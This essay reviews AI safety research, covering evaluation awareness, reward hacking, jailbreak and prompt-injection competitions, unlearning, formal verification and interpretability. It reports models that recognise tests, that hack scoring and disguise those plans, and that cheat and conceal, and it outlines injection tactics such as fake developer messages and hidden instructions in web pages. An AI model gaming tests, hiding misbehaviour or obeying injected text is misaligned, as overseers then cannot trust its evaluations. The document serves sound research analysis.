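Even a well-designed test may fail if the model can tell that it is being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The 2025 chapter on risk assessment did not discuss this problem. A year later the contributors wrote that it had already undermined some existing tests, and they gave Claude Opus 4.6 as their main example.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received one early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. In a statement that Anthropic printed in the system card, Apollo said the testing "should not provide evidence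 for or against the alignment" of the model.

A clean result is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 80 per cent of such models and never flags a safe one. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the test catches only 5 per cent of dangerous models because the others hide the tendency, passing lowers the chance only to about 9.5 per cent.

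The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. Its results on evaluation awareness were less reassuring. Opus 4.6 mentioned being under evaluation in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11.0 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5 (guessing would give 50). Anyone who looked only at what the models wrote would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling, even though the newer model was better at recognising tests. This is why *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the awareness a model states as a lower bound on its actual awareness.

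It is harder to establish how much recognising a test changes what a model does. The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its spoken awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when researchers tempted it to. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed remarks about testing in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most a small effect on the answers. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

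Evaluation awareness can skew test results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than it looks. Some researchers try to check test results by examining a model's internal workings, but those methods also have limits.

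### Field studies and uplift trials

Field studies avoid some of these problems by looking at what happens when people use AI. In one study cited by the 2026 contributors, researchers analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence nearly six months before journalists reported it. But field studies can't begin until people are using the system, and it is often difficult to tell how much of a change in people's lives is due to AI.

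In an uplift study, researchers estimate how much an AI system helps with a task by comparing people who have access to it with people who don't. The Singapore Consensus recommends such studies for judging whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, where a benchmark score gives little indication of what a person could do with the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could search the web, but only one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic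 sequence. They received no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce this difference. But the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

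Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step than in the group without AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the other group. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

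AI helped beginners far more with written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems done on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The two studies' figures don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. But a government relying only on the computer study would probably overestimate how much AI helped beginners with laboratory work in 2025, and one relying only on the laboratory trial might underestimate how much it helped with planning.

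The laboratory trial's method is about as good as any in AI safety research. The researchers registered the main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. But the trial took months and 153 people, its result was uncertain, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Most of the researchers work for Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, and they tested laboratory work rather than planning, but the 2026 contributors cite the trial among tests by "AI labs" of whether models help people plan biological attacks.

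### Structured risk analysis

Some harms have never happened, so nobody can measure how often they occur. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation deal with this by breaking an accident into steps and estimating the chance of each. They combine whatever evidence exists with expert judgement to produce an overall estimate, and they state its assumptions.

Errors in individual estimates multiply in such an analysis. Suppose an analyst estimates the risk of an AI-assisted attack by multiplying four probabilities: that someone tries, that the model gives real help, that the attacker obtains the materials and that the attack works. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the final figure could be out by a factor of 81 in either direction (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The analysis is still worth doing because it shows which estimate matters most and where better evidence would help. Both editions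 describe these techniques as "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment", so the shortfall here is in the adoption of existing methods.

Developers can use the results of a risk assessment in a safety case. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* described a safety case as a way to "convincingly demonstrate" that a system is safe. In 2026 the contributors wrote instead that a developer uses one to model risks, state assumptions and "convincingly argue" that the system is safe. The change may be only editorial, but the later wording is more accurate because a safety case can't be stronger than the tests it relies on.

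### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need enough access to find problems, while developers want to protect their trade secrets. Ideally, according to the contributors, the evaluator can't copy the model's parameters and the developer can't find out which tests the evaluator runs. A developer who knows the tests could prepare a model for them. In both editions the contributors wrote that secure methods are possible, and in 2026 they added that developers have not put in place all that is possible.

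METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far the practice of risk assessment has advanced. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw written reasoning, which ordinary users don't see. It also answered METR's questions about key safety claims. However, METR used the model through an interface OpenAI controls, and such an interface would normally let a company record what testers ask. METR also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on private information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

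The access was useful, but OpenAI decided how much to give METR and could have stopped it from publishing some of its findings. Better technology could keep the tests secret from the company, but it would not give an evaluator the right to publish.

### Loss-of-control assessment

The Singapore Consensus uses "loss of control" for situations where AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Assessors test whether models have the abilities this would require, such as evading oversight, gaining money or computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. They also test how readily models use those abilities against their developers' wishes.

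In 2025 the contributors stressed that experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control within several years. Some called it implausible and others likely. The 2026 chapter omits that passage and gives more space to experiments on particular abilities, such as copying oneself to another computer or resisting shutdown. These experiments have made the subject more concrete, but each result applies to one ability under particular conditions. The contributors still describe assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". In both editions they judge current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control.

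Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 is an example of a full argument. METR (2026) reviewed it and summarised its main claims. Anthropic argues that its tests found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals and that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests. The first finding is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden such goals, and evaluation awareness makes that harder to establish. Anthropic also argues that the model's limited ability to plan and to reason in secret would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's security and monitoring. This argument would hold even if the model did have bad goals, but it will become less convincing as models become more capable.

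Assessors may not be able to treat a drop in bad behaviour as progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. To tell a safer model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

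## Building safer systems: specification, training and resistance to attack

The second part of the Singapore Consensus covers how developers decide what a system should do, train it to do that, and protect it from people who try to make it do something else. Many of these methods work in experiments, but attackers can get round almost all of them. Judging their maturity fairly therefore means considering how much effort an attack takes and who is likely to attempt one.

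### Reward hacking

Developers often train a model by scoring its work automatically and adjusting the model to score higher. The score only approximates what they want, so the model can learn to raise it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

The 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* includes a case, documented by OpenAI, of a model writing programs that were scored automatically. The model looked for weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. To take a simpler case, suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists and tests it on three lists. A program that merely stores the three correct answers would get full marks but fail on every other list.

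The developer then trained the model to avoid such plans, and the model learned to disguise them. This kind of training can penalise only the plans it detects, so it penalises a well-hidden plan no more than an honest solution. The 2026 contributors repeat the case but leave out this result, though they discuss disguised reasoning in their chapter on control. The result matters for judging maturity because the obvious remedy made the problem harder to detect. Newer models still do similar things, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

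One proposed remedy is to design the system to treat the user's goal as unknown and infer it from what the user says and does. Researchers call this setting an "assistance game". Such a system would have less reason to maximize a literal score. But people's preferences are often incomplete, and an AI system can change them, so a system that learns what users want might also lead them to want whatever it can easily provide. The 2026 contributors list this as an unsolved problem.

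### Disagreement and written rules

Even with a perfect method for learning one person's wishes, developers would still have to decide whose wishes to follow. Both editions call disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable". A standard example from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, shows why more information would not settle the disagreement.

Suppose a chatbot can respond to political questions by giving an opinion, presenting several views or declining to answer. Three users rank these policies differently:

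| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Opinion | Several views | Decline |
| Ben | Several views | Decline | Opinion |
| Chloe | Decline | Opinion | Several views |

Two of the three prefer giving an opinion to presenting several views, two prefer presenting several views to declining, and two prefer declining to giving an opinion. Whichever policy the developer chooses, a majority prefers another. The developer already knows everyone's preferences, so measuring them better cannot help.

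Disagreement is still manageable because people often accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. The contributors give voting as an example and want researchers to develop something similar for AI. In 2026 they also warned of "pluralism washing", in which technical work on balancing opinions distracts from bias and from who holds power. Research can improve the procedures, but whether people accept them is partly political.

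Some developers now publish written model "specifications" or "constitutions", which set out how they want their models to behave. The 2026 contributors describe such documents as an emerging best practice and cite examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. Publication lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions, but it doesn't show that the model follows the rules or that the rules are good.

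The rules are also hard to write. The same laboratory procedure can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and a user can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A rule applied to one request at a time will miss the second problem, however well the model follows the rule.

### Filtering training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, when it learns from a vast collection of text. Developers can filter out documents on a dangerous subject before this stage begins. Attackers should then find it harder to extract that knowledge, because the model never learned it.

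O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the main experiment behind the Consensus's claims for this method. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. Their filter first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two listed words went to a small language model, which checked whether the text was about the dangerous topics. The word search cleared more than 90 per cent of documents, which needed no second check, so the filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second check and removed everything the word search flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

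O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge by proxy, using fairly harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of these questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

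The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on a smaller set of 24,453 documents about the dangerous topics. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters after a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted the whole attack, which made them more than ten times as resistant as models that relied on the best existing safeguards added after pretraining.

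Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues point out that good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and text on real weapons would probably take more expertise to assemble. But nobody yet knows how good an attacker's text would need to be.

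Filtering also fails completely against a simpler attack. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it. A model with a web search tool could find such passages itself, although a person with the same tool could find them too. Filtering seems to work for detailed factual knowledge but not for general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to help with a virus but not to write toxic text.

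The result is promising, but it comes from one subject area and from small models not trained as chatbots. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by August 2025, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the effect. The Consensus's support for the method is also less independent than it may appear, because Stephen Casper, a joint first author of the paper, was a lead writer of the 2026 edition.

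The same experiments also tested the Consensus's 2025 suggestion of teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote their biology documents to include errors and trained models on them, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In many cases the false documents raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

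### Unlearning and tampering

Machine unlearning is meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Engineers train the model to keep its activations unchanged on harmless text but to turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text, which scrambles the information that later parts of the model would use.

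Methods like circuit breaking can make a model much safer for ordinary users, but they tend to leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, and even harmless fine-tuning can make it accessible again. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

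Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, so the researchers also tried them together.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dangerous text | Holds for about 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Holds, perhaps slightly better |
| Giving the model a passage with the answer | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

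Combining the two methods covers more kinds of attack than either does alone, as defence in depth requires. But an attacker with the model's parameters can also combine attacks, and none of the defences withstood combined attacks of this kind.

The two editions of the Consensus give different figures for tamper resistance, which may come from different parts of the same range rather than reflect progress. In 2025 the contributors wrote that an attacker could often undo the best techniques with only dozens of fine-tuning steps. In 2026 they wrote that the best unlearning methods last for several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues had already given both figures in one paper in August 2025. Its abstract describes existing defences as weak beyond "a few dozen" steps, and its introduction describes them as failing within "several hundred" or fewer.

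Steps are also a poor unit for comparing studies. An attack of 100 steps with 64 documents per step and one of 400 steps with 16 documents per step both use 6,400 documents, so a defence that survives "four times as many steps" may have been tested against no more training than its rival. The resistance that filtering gives has clearly improved, but developers have to apply filtering before they pretrain a model, so they can't add it to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

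Developers who release open-weight models could test how badly their safeguards fail by fine-tuning the models for harm themselves, but few do, according to the 2026 contributors. Such a test would give only a lower bound on the danger.

### Adversarial training and jailbreaks

Most people use a leading model through its developer's website or app and cannot change its parameters, but they can still try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to break its rules. The usual defence is adversarial training. Developers collect attacks that work, train the model to respond safely to them, and then look for new attacks. Red-teaming supplies the attacks and tests the retrained model. Attackers can still invent attacks that the developers have not found and trained against.

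In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan AI ran a competition that was the largest public test of these defences up to that time. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break explicit rules in 44 simulated situations. In one, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though its user was identified as 14 years old.

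*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke the rules in every kind of situation. Some attackers wrote fake instructions that looked as if they came from the developer. Others inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was acceptable, or pretended that a new session had begun with different rules.

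The 2026 Consensus describes this result as over 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems, but this combines the number of successful attacks in one experiment with the number of models in another. The 60,000 successes came from the competition, which had 22 models, some of them unreleased. Afterwards, the organisers ran 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, including two that were not in the competition. The mistake does not weaken the argument, since attackers beat every model in the competition.

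The number of attempts is a better guide to the strength of the safeguards than the number of successes. Of 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) worked, so the models resisted most of them. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 per cent chance, an attacker would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 97 per cent chance within 100. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others. Still, the second experiment followed a similar pattern. A single attack made models break between 20 and 60 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, and most models had broken nearly all of them after 10 to 100 attacks.

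Attackers succeeded most often when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or a log file. These indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed into the chat. These rates are higher than 3.4 per cent because a session could include many attempts. An agent that reads strangers' emails is therefore at risk even if its user is honest.

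More capable models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks. Attacks that beat the strongest defences also tended to work on weaker models. Models from the same company often shared weaknesses, so a developer that uses one model to guard another from the same family may get less protection than it expects.

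A later competition offers a small sign of improvement. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the organisers had no successful attacks to include in their collection for some combinations of model and target behaviour. In the 2025 competition, every model was successfully attacked on every target. However, the two competitions used different tasks and models, and the lack of a successful attack could also mean that few people tried that combination. The organisers still collected 2,679 successful attacks covering all 41 target behaviours.

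### Why "always breakable" and "costlier to break" can both be true

Despite these failures, the 2026 contributors say developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards. They cite evidence from the UK AI Security Institute but give no figure for the increase. This claim is compatible with the competition results, because a safeguard that fails after enough attempts can still take longer to break than earlier ones, and that delay is useful.

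Suppose 10,000 people want a chatbot's help with a scam, and all but 100 would give up after an hour. If finding a jailbreak takes half an hour, all 10,000 can do it, but if it takes 20 hours, at most 100 will. The safeguard can still be broken, but it stops at least 99 per cent of the people who wanted to misuse the model. This is a large benefit for common crimes such as scams, where total harm depends on the number of offenders.

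For biological weapons, the remaining 100 matter most, because one capable and patient group could do enormous harm and 20 hours is a small part of such a project. A government worried about this threat should assume that determined attackers will get through, and ask what help the model would then give them. Making attacks take longer is still useful if it gives the developer time to notice repeated attempts and close the account, but that depends on how the model is monitored.

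The benefit also disappears if successful attacks spread. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took 20 hours to find, the other 9,900 people can copy it in a minute, at least until the developer blocks it. Some attacks in the 2025 competition worked against many models with few changes, and the organisers planned to keep their leaderboard private partly to prevent misuse.

A business's AI agents may read thousands of outside messages a day, and an attacker can send the same hidden instruction to many companies at almost no cost. Even a low success rate could be unacceptable if one success lets the attacker move money. The business would do better to limit what its agents can do than to rely on the model's training alone.

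Making attacks harder helps open-weight models least. An attacker can work on a private copy for as long as necessary, without the developer noticing, and then share the altered model with the safeguard already removed. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on how much effort the first successful attack takes, so a defence that withstands several hundred fine-tuning steps provides very little protection.

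### Honesty and model editing

Developers also want models to tell the truth when nobody is attacking them. A false statement may be a mistake or a deception, and the two call for different remedies. The contributors define dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes". Researchers can sometimes estimate these beliefs by examining a model's internal workings. The 2025 contributors acknowledged that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot do this. In practice, researchers can instead ask a model a question neutrally and then again under pressure to give a false answer. If the model changes a correct answer to a false one, it probably knew the second answer was false.

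Training on more accurate data reduces mistakes, and leading models make fewer than they used to. Developers can also design a system to cite sources, which helps users who check them. Deception is harder to train away, for much the same reason as reward hacking. People can reward only what they can judge, so training encourages false answers that convince them. Honesty can also conflict with other aims, since an accurate answer about making a weapon is more dangerous than a wrong one. A model can avoid that conflict by openly refusing to answer.

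In model editing, engineers change a small part of a model to correct a single fact or tendency, such as flattery, without retraining the rest. This is difficult because facts are connected. If engineers change the name of a company's chief executive, the model should also change its answer about who signs the annual report, but not its answers about other companies. The 2025 contributors judged the existing tools limited in effectiveness and not competitive with the alternatives. The 2026 edition has no separate entry on model editing, and its contributors report no breakthrough that would explain the omission.

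### Automated safety training

Trying out ideas is the slow part of much of this work, and AI systems can now do some of it. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak in language models with little human help. A larger study from the same Anthropic fellowship programme followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and hallucination.

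Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. If a second AI system approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. A method that raises a model's safety score from 0.40 to 0.91 closes 0.51 of a possible 0.60, or 85 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each problem using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so an agent could not get a high score by exploiting one easy test. The researchers also rejected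 methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, and the top-scoring methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never optimised for. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the problems. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

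Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the human researchers, who submitted ideas without being able to test and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Because the scores were noisy, picking the highest also overstates how well the agents did. Their low cost may matter more than their win. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a laboratory could use agents to try many ideas and people to examine the best ones.

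The main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The researchers also reduced all ten problems at once in week-long trials on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but there the agents optimised the results of the simulated audits that had served as an independent check in the main experiments. The jailbreak training used three fixed types of attack, so it does not show how the models would fare against 2,000 people competing for prizes.

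The agents also need a good test of success, and developers don't have one for every problem. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced reward hacking in a model with 2 billion parameters, but Anthropic says that reducing it in the training of its own models becomes harder.

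## Verification: formal guarantees and interpretability

A developer who has trained a model to behave well still has to show that it will. Red-teaming can expose failures, but verifying a frontier model in the strong sense means making a claim about every input it could receive, including those nobody has tried. The claim might be absolute (the model never helps anyone make a nerve agent) or quantitative (it does so in fewer than one conversation in a billion). Outsiders must be able to check the reasons for either kind of claim.

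The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* says that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, and the 2026 version repeats this judgement. Researchers are trying to provide stronger assurances by proving mathematically that a system obeys a rule and by looking inside a model to find out why it does what it does.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification needs a precise specification, a model of the system and its surroundings, and a proof that any system fitting the model meets the specification. Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a computer that may contact only two internet addresses. A small program, the gate, handles every connection the agent requests. It opens the connection if the address is on a fixed list and otherwise refuses. The specification is that the gate never opens a connection to an address outside the list.

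The proof has two cases. If the address is on the list, the specification allows the connection, and if it is not, the code blocks it. Every address falls into one of these cases, so the gate never breaks the rule. The proof covers all of the about 4.3 billion addresses allowed by the older standard for internet addresses, while testing a million would cover 0.02 per cent of them.

The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to connect, that nothing can alter the list, and that the computer runs the code as written. If someone has left a wireless card switched on, the proof is still valid, but the agent can connect through it. The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes formal verification as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and a buyer should examine those assumptions most closely.

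The proof holds whether the neural network inside the agent is harmless or malicious, because it allows for the network requesting any address. Nobody has to understand the network to rely on the proof. But the agent could still send stolen files to a permitted address, or write a convincing lie to the person reading its output. Proving that it won't is much harder, because an engineer can point to the line of code that makes the gate refuse a connection, but a network's refusal results from billions of numbers set by training.

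The proofs that both editions mention are about the software around a model, the measures that contain it and the code it writes. The 2025 contributors also hoped to turn some of what a network has learned into code, where proofs are easier. This code could include only knowledge that a person or the AI system itself can write down. They compared this to a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not the way she recognises her mother. Another idea was to build systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware. Even if the proofs covered only some parts, people would have less to supervise.

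The 2025 edition had a separate entry called "Guaranteed safety by design". The 2026 edition combines it with formal verification and puts "safe by design" in quotation marks. This presentation is more cautious, but the contributors' assessment of frontier systems is the same.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a safety specification, a "world model" that predicts what the system's actions will cause, and a verifier that checks the system against both. For an AI system that designs medicines, the specification might limit how toxic a molecule may be, and the world model would predict its toxicity. The verifier would then prove that the molecule is within the limit, or put an upper bound on the chance that it isn't. The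 gate needed no world model because its rule was only about which connections it opened. A rule about harm needs one because whether a piece of advice helps or kills someone can depend on the person.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. Someone can plant a trigger in a model that is practically impossible to find without knowing what it is. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. With numerical guarantees, a government could set a maximum failure rate for AI and require developers to show that they meet it, even if nobody understands how the network works internally.

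The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee. If a proof covers n steps and the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system should meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if the chance of error at each step is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand, although the proof is just as valid. A 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps requires a world model that is wrong at no more than about one step in 100,000. Someone has to establish that error rate through observation, which has the same limits as testing.

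Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate knowledge of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to allow for every way that things could go wrong. The knowledge might also exist only inside a network that nobody can read. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or readability, and suggest specifying a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. But the wider the range, the fewer useful actions can be proven safe. A chatbot that had to be safe whatever patients did with its advice, for example, could say almost nothing about medicines.

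Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is probably the best reason to fund the work, because an auditor can challenge a written assumption, but it doesn't show that the guarantees will be strong.

Writing the specification is also difficult. Engineers routinely write formal rules to stop robots colliding with things. Theorists have proposed formal definitions of harm too, but people disagree about borderline cases, and the effects of advice depend on who receives it. A developer could instead require that a model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which doesn't exist yet.

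Three of the paper's 17 authors, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, sat on the committees behind both editions of the Consensus. They had good reason to present the approach favourably, which makes the 2026 edition more credible when it describes such methods as neither common nor practical for frontier systems.

### Reading a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its answers. It differs from explainability, which links an output to parts of the input, such as the lines in a loan application that led to a refusal. The 2025 contributors called explainability tools "often unreliable", and the 2026 edition has no entry on them.

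*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) is one of the most detailed recent examples of mechanistic work. Anthropic released a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), on 6 July, seven weeks after the Singapore meeting, so the work is a useful check on the contributors' conclusions.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token it could write next. To find out what the list represents partway through, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to it would affect the model's scores for the next token and for later ones, then averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. The average shows what a pattern of numbers tends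 to make the model write in general, rather than in one conversation.

Let h be the list at some layer, J the table of average effects for that layer, and W the table that the model uses to turn its final list into scores. The method, called the Jacobian lens, computes W × norm(J × h), where "norm" rescales the numbers. The reading is the short list of words with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so relies on the middle layers representing information in the same way as the last one. This makes its readings unintelligible in earlier layers where the Jacobian lens still produces meaningful words. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens also produces mostly noise.

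A word could appear in the reading without influencing the answer, so researchers also change the model's internal representations and see what happens. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, discuss one of these tests in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked, the model said that the passage was in French, that the word for hello was "Bonjour" and that the old currency was the franc. The model was clearly using the representation to answer questions.

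Yet the model still wrote in Spanish when it continued the passage. Some of what a model does therefore bypasses the representations that the lens can read. According to Dehaene and colleagues, these representations account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass them. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to express. Auditors can treat a worrying reading as a reason to investigate, but they can't use a clean one to verify that a model is safe.

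### Internal methods against simpler ones

Looking inside a model is worth the effort only if it reveals something that easier methods miss. A "black-box baseline" is the result an auditor gets without looking inside, perhaps by questioning the model or reading what it writes. Suppose an auditor has 100 models with hidden flaws. Reading transcripts exposes the flaws in 70 of them. An internal method exposes the flaws in 60, but 55 of those are among the 70. The internal method adds only five, so the auditor might do better to read more transcripts.

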